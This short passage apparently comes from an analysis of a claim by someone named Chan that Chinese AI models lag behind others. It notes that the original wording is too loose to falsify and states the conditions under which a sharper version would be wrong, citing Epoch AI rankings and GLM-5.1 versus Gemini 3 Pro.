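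Chan's wording fits any lag of about three months or more, so almost no result could have proved it wrong. The rewritten claim would be wrong if Epoch AI had missed a better Chinese model released before 16 April, or if a revision moved GLM-5.1 above Gemini 3 Pro.
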